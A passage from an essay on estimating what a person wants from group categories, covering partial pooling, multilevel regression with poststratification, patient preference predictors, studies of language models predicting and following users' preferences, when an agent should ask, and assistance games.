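Here n is the number of people (or houses) sampled from the narrow group, and k is the variance within narrow groups divided by the variance between them.

The weight on each mean depends on how far it is likely to be from the narrow group's true mean. Let σ² be the variance within a narrow group and τ² the variance between the true means of the narrow groups. As estimates of the narrow group's true mean, the average of n respondents from that group has an error variance of σ²/n, and the broad mean has an error variance of τ². *Introduction to Multilevel Models* weights each mean by the inverse of its variance, which gives n/σ² and 1/τ². Multiplying both by σ² gives n and σ²/τ², so k = σ²/τ².

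Suppose that the narrowest category with any data on the guest is retired Hindu teachers from Kolkata. The four in the survey rated a lamb dish 90 out of 100 on average, and Hindus as a whole rated it 50. If k is 12, the teachers' average gets a weight of 4/(4 + 12), or one-quarter:

0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60

With 12 teachers the estimate would be 70, and with 108 it would be 86.

So k is the number of respondents at which the two means count equally. In the radon data it is about 5. For a county with fewer than five measured houses, the other counties are a better guide than the county's own average, and Lac Qui Parle's two houses get less than a third of the weight. A k of 12 means that the narrow groups account for 1/13 of the variance in ratings, or about 8%. The less variance the narrow groups account for, the larger k is, and the more respondents we need before giving a narrow group's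 mean much weight.

The 60 is an estimate of the average among all retired Hindu teachers from Kolkata. It is also our best guess at this guest's rating if we know nothing else about her, but her actual rating could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

The formula assumes that we have no reason to expect a particular narrow group to be unusual. Suppose a survey reached only four Jains and all four were vegetarian. With a k of 12 and a broad figure of 39%, the share of Indian adults who are vegetarian, the estimate for Jains would be 54%. Anyone who knows that Jain teaching forbids killing animals would expect a much higher figure, and Pew found 92%. Gelman and Hill's fuller models let the analyst include such facts about each group, so that a small group's estimate moves towards what we would expect of a group like it.

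We also have to decide which broad group to pool towards. The four teachers are Hindus, pensioners and residents of Kolkata as well as teachers, and each of those categories has its own average. A multilevel regression can use all the categories together and estimate how much each contributes. We then don't have to pick a single reference class, but someone still has to choose which categories go into the model.

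### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters use partial pooling to estimate opinion in places where they have hardly any respondents. *An introduction to multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating constituency opinion* describes the standard method, MRP, which uses a large national sample.

The analyst first fits a multilevel regression that predicts each respondent's answer from categories such as age, sex, education and place. She then uses it to predict what share of each type of resident in each place holds the opinion, including types the poll missed there. Finally, she weights each prediction by the number of such residents in the census. If a constituency has 30,000 graduates and 70,000 other adults, and the model predicts 60% support among the graduates and 40% among the others, the estimate for the constituency is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46%.

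The statistician Yajuan Si says the method's regression steadies the estimates for small groups, and its census weights correct for a sample that has too many of some kinds of people.

The weights require population counts for every combination of categories in the model, so an analyst without counts by religion cannot include religion. *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* examined more cases and a wider range of opinions than earlier, generally optimistic studies, and found that the method performed much better in some cases than in others. Auslen (2024), in *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls*, notes that the method is generally less accurate when pollsters select respondents in geographical clusters.

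A model's estimate for a constituency can be accurate and still be little help in serving one resident. A model can also get the total wrong while reliably distinguishing the voters who want something from those who don't. Suppose that half of a constituency's voters want a new road, and that a model assigns a 90% chance of wanting it to each voter who does and a 20% chance to each voter who doesn't. The average is 55%, which overestimates support by 5 points, but anyone who guessed that the voters rated above 50% want the road and the rest don't would be right every time.

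This mismatch makes MRP hard to check. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2024) explain that adding up a model's errors about individuals is a poor way to judge its estimates for groups. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group's average. According to the blog post *survey statistics individualism doesnt work even when weighted* (2026), weighting the individual errors to match the population does not solve the problem, because the aggregation itself causes it.

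### The case of Mr T

Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can no longer swallow or speak, and his airway may soon close. His wife died many years ago, and he has no children, other relatives or friends. He will probably die within weeks without procedures such as a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe), and within six months even with them.

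One of Mr T's doctors, Dr J, mentions an article reporting that Black patients consistently tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life. He asks whether the team should conclude that Mr T would want the tubes. An oncologist, Dr O, doubts that figures about a population apply to decisions about particular patients.

Even if the figures did apply, most Black patients in this condition might still not want a tracheostomy, so Dr J's conclusion would not follow. Race is also only one of the categories Mr T belongs to. He is a man, a widower, 88 years old and close to death, and Dr J cites no figures for any of these.

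A patient preference predictor, an algorithm that predicts which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen, could take several such facts into account. Sharadin assumes that doctors may sometimes use one, and asks how anyone could build one in a principled way. He sets aside whether bare statistics can justify a decision about an individual, which he discussed in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018).

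The *scope problem* is to decide which facts about a person may be used to predict what they want. Sharadin thinks some facts should be excluded even if they improve the predictions. Suppose victims of long-term domestic abuse are less likely to want palliative care because they have come to believe they deserve to suffer. Sharadin argues that we cannot work out how to treat a patient from a preference based on such a false belief. Or suppose preferring American football to basketball predicts what treatment people want. Sharadin finds it natural to use a patient's religion but not his taste in sport, because religion is central to most people's identity, and people want decisions about their lives to be based on what is central to them.

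The *weight problem* is deciding how much each input should count. Two people may agree to use both ethnicity and religion but disagree about how much each should count, so their models could recommend different treatments for the same patient. Sharadin finds it hard to imagine what data could show that ethnicity should always count, say, one-third as much as religion for patients who are both Asian and Catholic.

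Sharadin thinks well-informed people could keep disagreeing about both questions without anyone making a mistake. If so, doctors will face several reasonable models that give incompatible predictions, which he calls the *multiple reasonable models problem*. He compares it with a dispute over whether a patient's new spouse or adult child should be the surrogate who makes the patient's decisions. Where the law sets no order of priority, doctors can ask the two to decide together. He suggests doctors should likewise give equal weight to competing models, since choosing one would be arbitrary. He admits this still requires some account of which models are reasonable.

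### How far data can settle the weights

The weight problem is less serious than Sharadin suggests. A predictor does not need a fixed rule, such as ethnicity always counting one-third as much as religion. Researchers can ask many people which treatments they would want and fit a model to the answers. The model can include a separate term for Asian Catholics, with its estimate pulled partway towards what ethnicity and religion would each lead us to expect. If the aim is to predict what patients would choose, the best weights are those that most accurately predict the answers of respondents held back from the fitting.

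Sharadin accepts that data might narrow the weights to a likely range, but says that people could still reasonably disagree within it. However, more respondents will narrow a range that is wide only because the sample is small, whereas they would not reduce a disagreement about how much religion matters in life.

Data can also help resolve large disagreements between models. Consider all the patients for whom one model's predicted chance of wanting a feeding tube is more than 20 points higher than another's. If researchers survey similar people, the share who want the tube cannot be within 10 points of both models' average predictions. At least one model is therefore wrong about this group, and the researchers can correct it. If they keep doing this with enough data, the two models will eventually agree closely about nearly everyone.

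This does not guarantee agreement about Mr T, since nobody can check the predictions against his answer. The survey answers would also come from people well enough to give them, who might choose differently if they were dying.

### Why accuracy does not settle the inputs

Fitting a model to data does not solve the scope problem, because someone has to choose the inputs first. If taste in sport helps to predict treatment preferences, including it will make a well-fitted model more accurate. Testing can identify useless inputs, but excluding a useful one as improper requires a reason that testing cannot provide.

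Sharadin's reason for excluding sport is not very convincing. If Mr T's love of basketball helped to predict that he would refuse a feeding tube, it would only be evidence of his wish, and the decision would still rest on that wish. The test of what is central to a person's identity would also often admit race, because race is central to many people's identity. This is awkward because race is the input in this case most open to the charge of stereotyping.

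If a history of domestic abuse affects what a woman would choose, a model that omits this history predicts her choice less accurately. Omitting it may still be right, but the purpose is then to give her what she would want if she valued herself properly. That requires a separate argument for why some of her preferences should not count, particularly if doctors would honour those preferences had she stated them herself.

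Excluding a fact does not necessarily remove its influence. Gelman and Hill point out that adding an input to a regression can change the weight on another input if the two are correlated. Removing an input can do the same. If a committee bars race from the model but keeps religion and neighbourhood, the refitted weights on those two may carry some of the influence race would have had. The committee would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and it could not settle the question by checking how well the model fits the data.

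### Giving the models equal weight

Sharadin's proposal also describes two different calculations. He speaks of giving competing models equal weight, but says that in practice this means updating on their predictions "as independent pieces of evidence". Suppose that the doctors start at 50%, and that one model gives Mr T an 80% chance of wanting the feeding tube and the other 40%. Equal weighting gives the average, 60%. If the predictions are independent evidence, we multiply the odds, 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67, which gives a probability of 73%. If the doctors would insert the tube only when the chance was above two-thirds, they would insert it under the second calculation but not the first.

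Averaging is probably safer, because two models fitted to the same survey are not independent. If both gave 80%, treating them as independent would raise the figure to 94%, even though the second model might add no new information. But an average depends on how we count models. If three teams build nearly identical models that rely heavily on religion and a fourth builds one that relies on age, religion gets most of the weight because more teams chose it.

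Giving the models equal weight makes most sense when they differ for reasons nobody can yet test. It is harder to defend as a compromise when people disagree about whether a model should use a particular input. Suppose a model that includes race gives Mr T a 60% chance of wanting the tube, and one that excludes it gives 40%. A doctor who thinks race is legitimate evidence will consider the average of 50% too low, and a doctor who thinks race should play no part will object that race has still raised the figure by 10 points.

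## Weighing the category against the person's own words, and when to ask

Mr T's doctors had to rely on categories because he could no longer speak. An agent usually has other evidence, such as a past order or a remark, or can ask. How far this evidence should move a guess based on a category depends partly on how much people in the category differ from one another, which the category's average does not show.

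Suppose the members of two groups often choose between a mild dish and a hot one, and 80% of the choices in each group are mild. In the first group, nearly all members usually choose mild and occasionally hot. In the second, most members almost always choose mild, and a minority usually choose hot. The assistant knows a guest's group and has seen her order once, when she chose the hot dish. How likely is she to choose mild next time?

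Let θ be the share of her own choices that go to the mild dish. A standard way to describe how θ varies within a group is a *beta distribution*, Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b). If we then see her choose mild m times and hot h times, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + m, b + h), and our estimate for her next choice becomes

(a + m) / (a + b + m + h)

So a and b work like choices we have already seen her make. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have an average of 80%, but they describe different groups. Beta(8, 2) describes a group whose members are alike, in which 86% choose mild between 60% and 95% of the time and only 2% choose hot more often than mild. Beta(0.8, 0.2) describes a divided group, in which 59% choose mild more than nine times in ten and 17% choose hot more often than mild.

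| What the assistant has seen her choose | Members alike, Beta(8, 2) | Firm camps, Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Mild once | 82% | 90% |
| Hot once | 73% | 40% |
| Hot twice | 67% | 27% |
| Hot three times | 62% | 20% |

After one hot order, the estimate falls to 8/11, or 73%, in the first group and to 0.8/2, or 40%, in the second. Almost anyone in the first group orders the hot dish now and then, so one such order is weak evidence of her taste. In the second group, people who like mild food rarely order anything else, so she is probably one of the people who like hot food.

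How quickly we should stop relying on a label therefore depends on how alike the group's members are, which we can't learn from the group average. The sum a + b plays the same role here as k did in partial pooling. It is 10 for the first group and 1 for the second, so a single choice gets a weight of 1/11 in the first group and 1/2 in the second.

A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish the two groups, because it finds 80% in both. Researchers need at least two answers from each person. Two choices by the same person would match 71% of the time in the first group and 84% in the second. Without such data, we have to judge from what we know about the subject. People tend to follow religious diets consistently, so a guest who once ordered lamb is probably not a vegetarian, even if most of her group are.

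A clear statement about the dinner in question is usually much stronger evidence than one past order. Suppose a Jain guest's booking says she wants lamb, and clerks enter the wrong meal 2% of the time. If everyone asks for what they want, that entry is 49 times as likely for someone who wants lamb as for someone who wants a vegetarian meal. Before seeing the entry, the assistant had odds of 92 to 8 that she was vegetarian. Dividing those odds by 49 lowers the chance to 19%. For a Hindu guest, the chance would fall from 44% to under 2%. The assistant should therefore favor a fairly reliable record of what the person said over even a very informative label.

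But an agent can update correctly and still never learn of its mistake if its own behaviour prevents it from seeing contrary evidence. If the assistant offers the guest only mild dishes because of her group, it will record only mild orders. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, describes a similar process in which stereotypes shape the first model of a user, and filtering and confirmation bias then stabilise that model until it resists correction.

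### How much a person's other views add to her category

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. It used records from Debate.org, a website where people voted on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal" or "Bishops are more valuable than knights in chess". Nine open-weight language models tried to predict the most recent fifth of each user's stances, for 5,775 users. The models received either no information about the user, only demographic details, only the user's earlier stances, or both.

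The scores below are macro F1, averaged over the nine models. Macro F1 weights identifying agreement and identifying disagreement equally, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common answer. Random guessing would score about 50, and perfect prediction would score 100.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
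| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sport | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Demographics improved predictions about religion and politics, where they were slightly more useful than the user's earlier stances. They barely helped with sport and made predictions about entertainment slightly worse. For both sport and entertainment, earlier stances worked better alone than combined with demographics. Malone and colleagues suggest that tastes in these areas depend more on personal experience, while political and religious beliefs are tied to group membership.

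That explanation is plausible, but the demographic details included each user's self-described political and religious ideology as well as age, sex and income. A user who describes himself as "Agnostic" has more or less told us what he thinks of the proposition "There is a god". Some of the gain in religion and politics therefore comes from people's own statements, and age, sex and income alone would probably have helped less.

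Across all topics, demographics added 5.5 points and earlier stances added 6, but together they added only 7.3. The two overlap a good deal, since someone who says that God did not create the universe also reveals something about their religion.

These scores are all low. The best model, Phi-4, reached 63.5 with both kinds of information. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most of them did worse when they received more than 50 earlier stances. Malone and colleagues did not test a larger model or have humans attempt the same task, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from people being hard to predict and how much from the models' limitations.

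### Simulating people from interviews

A few recorded stances are a thin description of someone. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews instead, in which an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

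The researchers then compared the simulated answers with the participants' own answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, participants retook the survey two weeks later, and they repeated 81% of their earlier answers. The simulations matched 69% of the participants' answers, which is 85% of the rate at which participants matched themselves. Simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% of that rate.

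Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a revision titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Simulations based on demographics matched 60.4% of participants' answers, barely more than the 59.3% matched by giving the most common answer to every question. Simulations with an interview matched 69.4%, and those with an interview and a separate survey matched 72.8%. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again.

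An agent may get most of this benefit from less than two hours of conversation. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model also did more than look up what people had said, since the interviews stated the answer to only about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

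The participants also played five games in which they could share or keep real money, and the interviews did not help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, every kind of simulation missed the participant's choice by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. So a long account of someone's life and opinions can be good evidence about her other opinions without being good evidence about what she does with money.

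Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from even more data in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their "digital twins" were language models prompted with a real person's answers to over 500 questions. The answers came from a public dataset introduced in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which reported that such twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Those first tests did not compare the twins with models given only demographics. Peng and colleagues made that comparison in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

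Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Twins given all 500 answers scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers were more useful for ranking people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.197 with all the answers, 0.145 with demographics only, and 0.080 with no personal information.

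Peng and colleagues compare the base model to a prior belief that the personal data should update. They conclude that the update is too small and that the twins rely too much on stereotypes. On average, a full twin's answers differed from the demographic twin's by 0.132 of the scale and from the real person's by 0.252. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

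These two findings are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem. If the 500 answers have little bearing on a new question, a good predictor should stay close to the demographic guess, and its guesses should vary less from person to person than the real answers do. Real answers also contain unpredictable noise. To show that the twins gave the personal data too little weight, we would need a method that predicts better from the same data. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1, the model in their main test.

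Park and colleagues' newer results show that the pull towards the group is not inevitable. Among 200 of their participants, a demographic simulation matched the person's answers 61% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time. A simulation based on an interview and survey matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the generic simulation's 64%. These results may differ from Peng and colleagues' because the General Social Survey covers attitudes that people also discussed in their interviews, while Peng and colleagues' studies often involved unfamiliar tasks.

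Low average error therefore doesn't show that a system has taken account of the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. Many made predictions close to those they would have made for anyone, which gives a small error for people with typical scores and a large one for people with unusually high or low scores.

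### Whether language models follow stated wishes

An assistant may not need to infer what a user wants, because she has already said it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants act on what users have told them. Their benchmark, PrefEval, contains 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways. A user might say "I don't like jazz" and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote each request so that a typical answer would probably go against the preference, and put unrelated conversation between the two.

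Most of the models tested followed an explicit preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of conversation about other things. The table shows results for restaurant requests from three of the strongest models of 2024. For the reminder condition, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
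| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, a reminder that did not repeat the user's preference was enough to make Gemini follow that preference 91% of the time, so the models had evidently not lost it. Without the reminder, they had answered as they would have answered anyone. After 300 turns, the reminder still worked for o1-preview but not for the other two models.

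These models are well out of date, and the requests were deliberately difficult. Most people who ask about restaurants have not stated a preference that rules out the usual suggestions, so the models would have failed less often in ordinary use.

*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested somewhat newer models on preferences that users had revealed only indirectly. The models correctly identified a user's own preferences about 42% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish them from other people's. Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the text to a quarter of its length, did not help significantly. Models with strong reasoning did best, so the main difficulty seems to have been interpreting what users said rather than finding it.

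An assistant can also give a person's history too much weight. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user planning a child's birthday party says budget is not a concern. She once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, so an assistant might infer that she is careful with money and suggest a cheap party. The assistant would be using evidence about her as an individual, but it would make the same mistake as if it had stereotyped her, because it would put a guess about what she is like above what she just said she wants.

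Ignoring a stated wish does more harm in medicine. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases based on real patient notes, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. He added either one of 12 patient statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

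The models reported taking the patient's values into account every time a patient stated any. Their ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. Basu also chose eight statements that should clearly make treatment more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the expected direction on all eight, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and GPT-5.2's on six, and Gemini 3 Pro's on five.

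The scale's full four-point range is an unfair standard for judging the shifts, which Basu considers modest. DeepSeek-R1 gave a rating of 3 when the patient stated no preference, so its rating could move by at most two points, and the average shift was more than half of that. The average also includes statements that should not affect aggressiveness, such as a wish to hear all the options. Nobody established how far a good doctor's rating would have moved in these cases.

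The results on direction are more worrying, because a doctor may be falsely reassured if a model's answer states that it considered the patient's wish but its recommendation does not move towards that wish. But the evidence is limited, because Basu ran each combination only once, on two cases, and the models rated their own recommendations. When he had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering, its ratings moved slightly less than they had without the list, but he tested this on only one case.

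### When to ask

If an agent doesn't know what someone wants, it can often ask her. But questions take time, and a person who delegates a task usually wants to avoid making some of the decisions herself. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a venue for a dinner and tells the assistant, "You have what you need." If the assistant then asks whether the venue should let guests bring their own wine, it hands the work back to her.

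Let q be the chance that acting on the category is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Acting has an expected loss of q × L. Asking costs c, and if the person gives a reliable answer there is no further loss. So the agent should act on the category when

q × L < c

and ask when q × L is greater than c. Suppose that the category supports a guess with an 80% chance of being right, so that q is 0.2, and that asking costs 1. If a mistake would cost 3, the expected loss from acting is 0.6, and the agent should act. If a mistake would cost 50, the expected loss is 10, and the agent should ask. The two options are equally good when a mistake costs 5.

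The same guess can therefore be good enough for choosing a film but not for booking an operation. Whether an 80% guess is accurate enough depends on the two other numbers as well.

The rule also makes some labels useful even though they don't change the best guess, because they change whether the agent should ask. Take the two earlier groups, in which 70% and 90% preferred option A, and suppose that a mistake has a loss of 5 and a question has a loss of 1. Choosing A without asking has an expected loss of 1.5 for a member of the first group and 0.5 for a member of the second, so the agent should ask only members of the first group. If the groups are the same size, the average loss is 0.75 per person, compared with 1 if the agent asked everyone or no one.

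When some mistakes are worse than others, q × L becomes the expected harm of the best available guess. With the harms assumed for the airline dinner, this is 0.56 for a Hindu guest from an unknown region, 0.36 for one from the East and 0.08 for a Jain. If messaging the guest counts as a harm of 0.2, the assistant should message either Hindu guest but order lentils for the Jain without asking.

Asking is less valuable when the answer may be wrong. If the agent would follow an answer that is wrong with probability e, asking is worthwhile only when (q − e) × L is greater than c. Suppose the assistant's guess is 80% likely to be right, and it can reach the guest only over a bad line, on which it hears the wrong choice a quarter of the time. If both mistakes are equally bad, it should not call, because even if it heard her choose the other option, its own guess would still have a 57% chance of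 being right.

An answer may also be useful more than once. A mistake that costs 3 does not justify a question about one dinner, but if the assistant will order two dinners for the same guest, the expected loss from guessing is 1.2 and the question is worth its cost. (This assumes that she would not complain about the first dinner. If she would, the assistant could learn from the complaint.)

Group statistics can help an agent decide what to ask. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from many simulated users that people differ over when it should offer help, how much it should do without permission and how it should talk. This gave it a short list of things to find out, but the paper concludes that the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences from that user.

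The loss from a wrong guess, L, is larger when the action is irreversible, because the person has to live with the result. A guest who gets the wrong dinner can ask for another, so she loses at most the trouble of replacing it. Suppose instead that an agent is clearing a storage unit for an owner who is travelling and can't be reached. Based on her category, the agent estimates an 80% chance that she wants everything thrown away, and it puts the loss from wrongly doing so at 50. The expected loss from throwing everything away now is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If storage costs 1 a month, the agent can justify waiting up to ten months to ask her, even though she probably wants everything thrown away.

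When a person can't answer, or can't answer in time, c is effectively infinite. The agent should then choose the action with the lowest expected harm, and its options include actions that gain time. It should also look harder for other individual evidence, such as an old letter or a past choice in similar circumstances. Silence is not evidence that the person agrees with the guess, since she may not have seen the question, like the guest on the plane who hasn't read the message about lentils.

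### Assistance games

Under the rule above, a designer has to add asking as a separate step. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting, now often called an *assistance game*, in which asking follows from the agent's goal.

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R. Its formal definition includes a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how actions change the state. The players share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ now stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and both players know that distribution. They try to maximise the total reward, in which later rewards may count for less.

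The robot's goal is to give the human what she wants, though it does not know at first what that is. This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone who acts as if it were not there. In an assistance game, asking a question is an action like any other, so the robot asks if the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. The human also has a reason to teach the robot, because it will act on what it learns.

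Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. If it acted without evidence, it should make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it could first learn θ exactly, it would switch to 90 paperclips when θ was above 5/9 and to 90 staples when θ was below 4/9. Its expected reward would then be about 67.8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 17.8 in reward to learn θ.

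Now suppose the human slightly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that expected her to do this would conclude that θ was probably well above one-half and make 90 paperclips, for another 46.8. But if both understood that one of each meant "I have no strong preference", she could make one of each, for a reward of 1, and the robot would then make 50 of each, for another 50. She would lose 0.04 on the items she made herself and gain 3.2 on the robot's. A system that only watched people's natural behaviour would miss this kind of signal.

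Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players can do as well as possible when the robot considers only the current state and its present beliefs about θ, so it doesn't need separate rules for different kinds of evidence. A category can supply its starting beliefs, and the human's words and choices then update them. If the robot knows that everyone in the human's occupation has a θ of at least 0.8, it should make 90 paperclips without asking, since no answer could change what it does.

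The game fits real people imperfectly because it assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and that this does not change. The robot also needs a correct account of how her actions reflect her wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it cannot get from her behaviour alone.

The robot's starting beliefs also matter, because if it gives a preference zero probability, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the person says. A robot that took every Jain to be vegetarian, instead of 92% of them, would have no reason to ask a Jain guest what she wanted. If she asked for lamb, it would have to conclude that she had misspoken.

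## What a person's standing says about her priorities

An agent assigning seats on a crowded train has one seat free. It knows only that one of the standing passengers is over 75 and that the railway's rules give that age group priority for seats.

"Over 75" is a label of *standing* here, meaning a person's established position in a group or institution, such as rank, seniority, membership or legal status. Other examples are senior employee, refugee, parent, pensioner and welfare recipient. The label "Hindu" helped the airline's assistant only as evidence of what the guest wanted to eat. An agent can learn something about a person's needs, entitlements, duties and wishes from a single label of standing.

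| | On the train | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs | Standing for an hour is more likely to hurt her than a younger passenger | Her state of health |
| Entitlements | She has first claim to a free seat | The railway's rules |
| Duties | She must show proof of her age if the guard asks | The railway's rules |
| Wishes | She may want to sit, or may prefer to stand by the door | Her own answer |

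A person over 75 certainly has the claim and the duty, regardless of any survey of old people, but she only probably has the need and the wish, because people over 75 differ a good deal in both.

A passenger's need for a seat, her willingness to take one and her claim to one are separate, so knowing one does not settle the others. A woman with a painful hip may refuse a seat because she hates to look frail, and a fit woman may be glad to sit down. A passenger with priority who turns down one seat still has first claim to the next.

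Duties also make behaviour harder to interpret. A welfare recipient who attends a job course every week may go only because she would otherwise lose her payments. An agent that didn't know about this requirement might conclude that she liked the course and sign her up for another.

### Acting on a role without forecasting a wish

Suppose a man of 30 who has just finished a night shift is standing next to the woman. The agent estimates a 90% chance that he wants the seat and a 60% chance that she does. If it gave the seat to whoever was more likely to want it, he would get it, and she would lose something the railway had promised her. If it follows the rule, it doesn't need either estimate, because it offers the seat to her first and then to him if she declines.

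*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends a more general version of this approach. People's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI system with them. The paper proposes that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

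That proposal is about the AI system's roles rather than the passenger's. But the two are connected, because people expect whoever allots the seats to respect passengers' standing, among other things.

Even a perfect forecast of what people want can't fully replace shared expectations. If ten passengers want the seat, the agent can't determine who should have it from how much each of them wants it, unless everyone has already agreed that it goes to the person who wants it most. Shared expectations are also public, so the woman can decide to travel knowing she has first claim, and the man can understand why he has to stand.

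The agent's choice is less clear when the person in a role wants something else, because the agent has to know whom the role's expectation benefits before letting her wish override it. If the woman would rather stand, she can waive her claim to a seat, because the rule exists for her benefit. But a parent owes it to her son to collect him from school, so an agent that keeps her diary can't cancel the trip just because she would prefer to see a film, though it could help her find someone else to go.

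The rule may also not cover the case. If the woman wants her pregnant daughter to have the seat, the agent needs to know whether she can transfer her claim to someone else, and the railway may never have considered that.

People expect a good assistant to find out what they want. An agent that the woman hires to plan her whole journey will fail in that role if it never learns that she likes to stand by the door. The standards of the role can limit which of her wishes the agent acts on, but it still has to infer what those wishes are.

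Shared expectations can be unfair too. Colleagues may expect an older employee to step aside for a younger one, whether or not she wants to. Negotiation is supposed to correct this, but people of low standing often have little say in it, so others decide what they need. Several experiments have tested how well others judge those needs.

### Beliefs about what matters to people of low standing

*Demeaning* (Schroeder and Epley, 2020) tested whether people underrate the psychological needs of others. In one experiment, 925 adults each rated the importance of 15 needs for a single target, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the needs were physical, such as food and sleep, and others were psychological, such as self-esteem, a purpose in life and the freedom to make one's own choices.

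| Target | Average importance of psychological needs |
| --- | --- |
| Oneself, a close friend or a lawyer | 5.41 or higher |
| An elderly person | 4.93 |
| A child | 4.23 |
| A homeless person | 3.99 |
| A chimpanzee | 3.11 |
| A drug addict | 2.82 |

Participants thought food, drink and sleep mattered about as much to elderly and homeless people as to themselves. Someone who sees the woman on the train may therefore think more readily of her tired legs than of her wish to manage by herself.

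These ratings alone don't show that anyone was wrong. The participants' average age was 35, and people's priorities may really change by 75. Schroeder and Epley did not ask any old people to rate their own needs, but they did ask homeless people.

In that study, 107 students at a university in Berkeley and 101 homeless people living nearby rated three needs from 1 to 10, both for themselves and for a typical member of the other group.

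| | Satisfying hunger | Feeling respected | Meaning and purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, about themselves | 7.65 | 7.32 | 8.02 |
| Students, about homeless people | 8.76 | 5.88 | 5.79 |
| Homeless people, about themselves | 7.29 | 6.88 | 8.23 |

The students' guesses were too high for hunger and too low for the other two needs, especially meaning. When they ranked the needs instead, 41% put meaning first for themselves, but only 7% thought a homeless person would.

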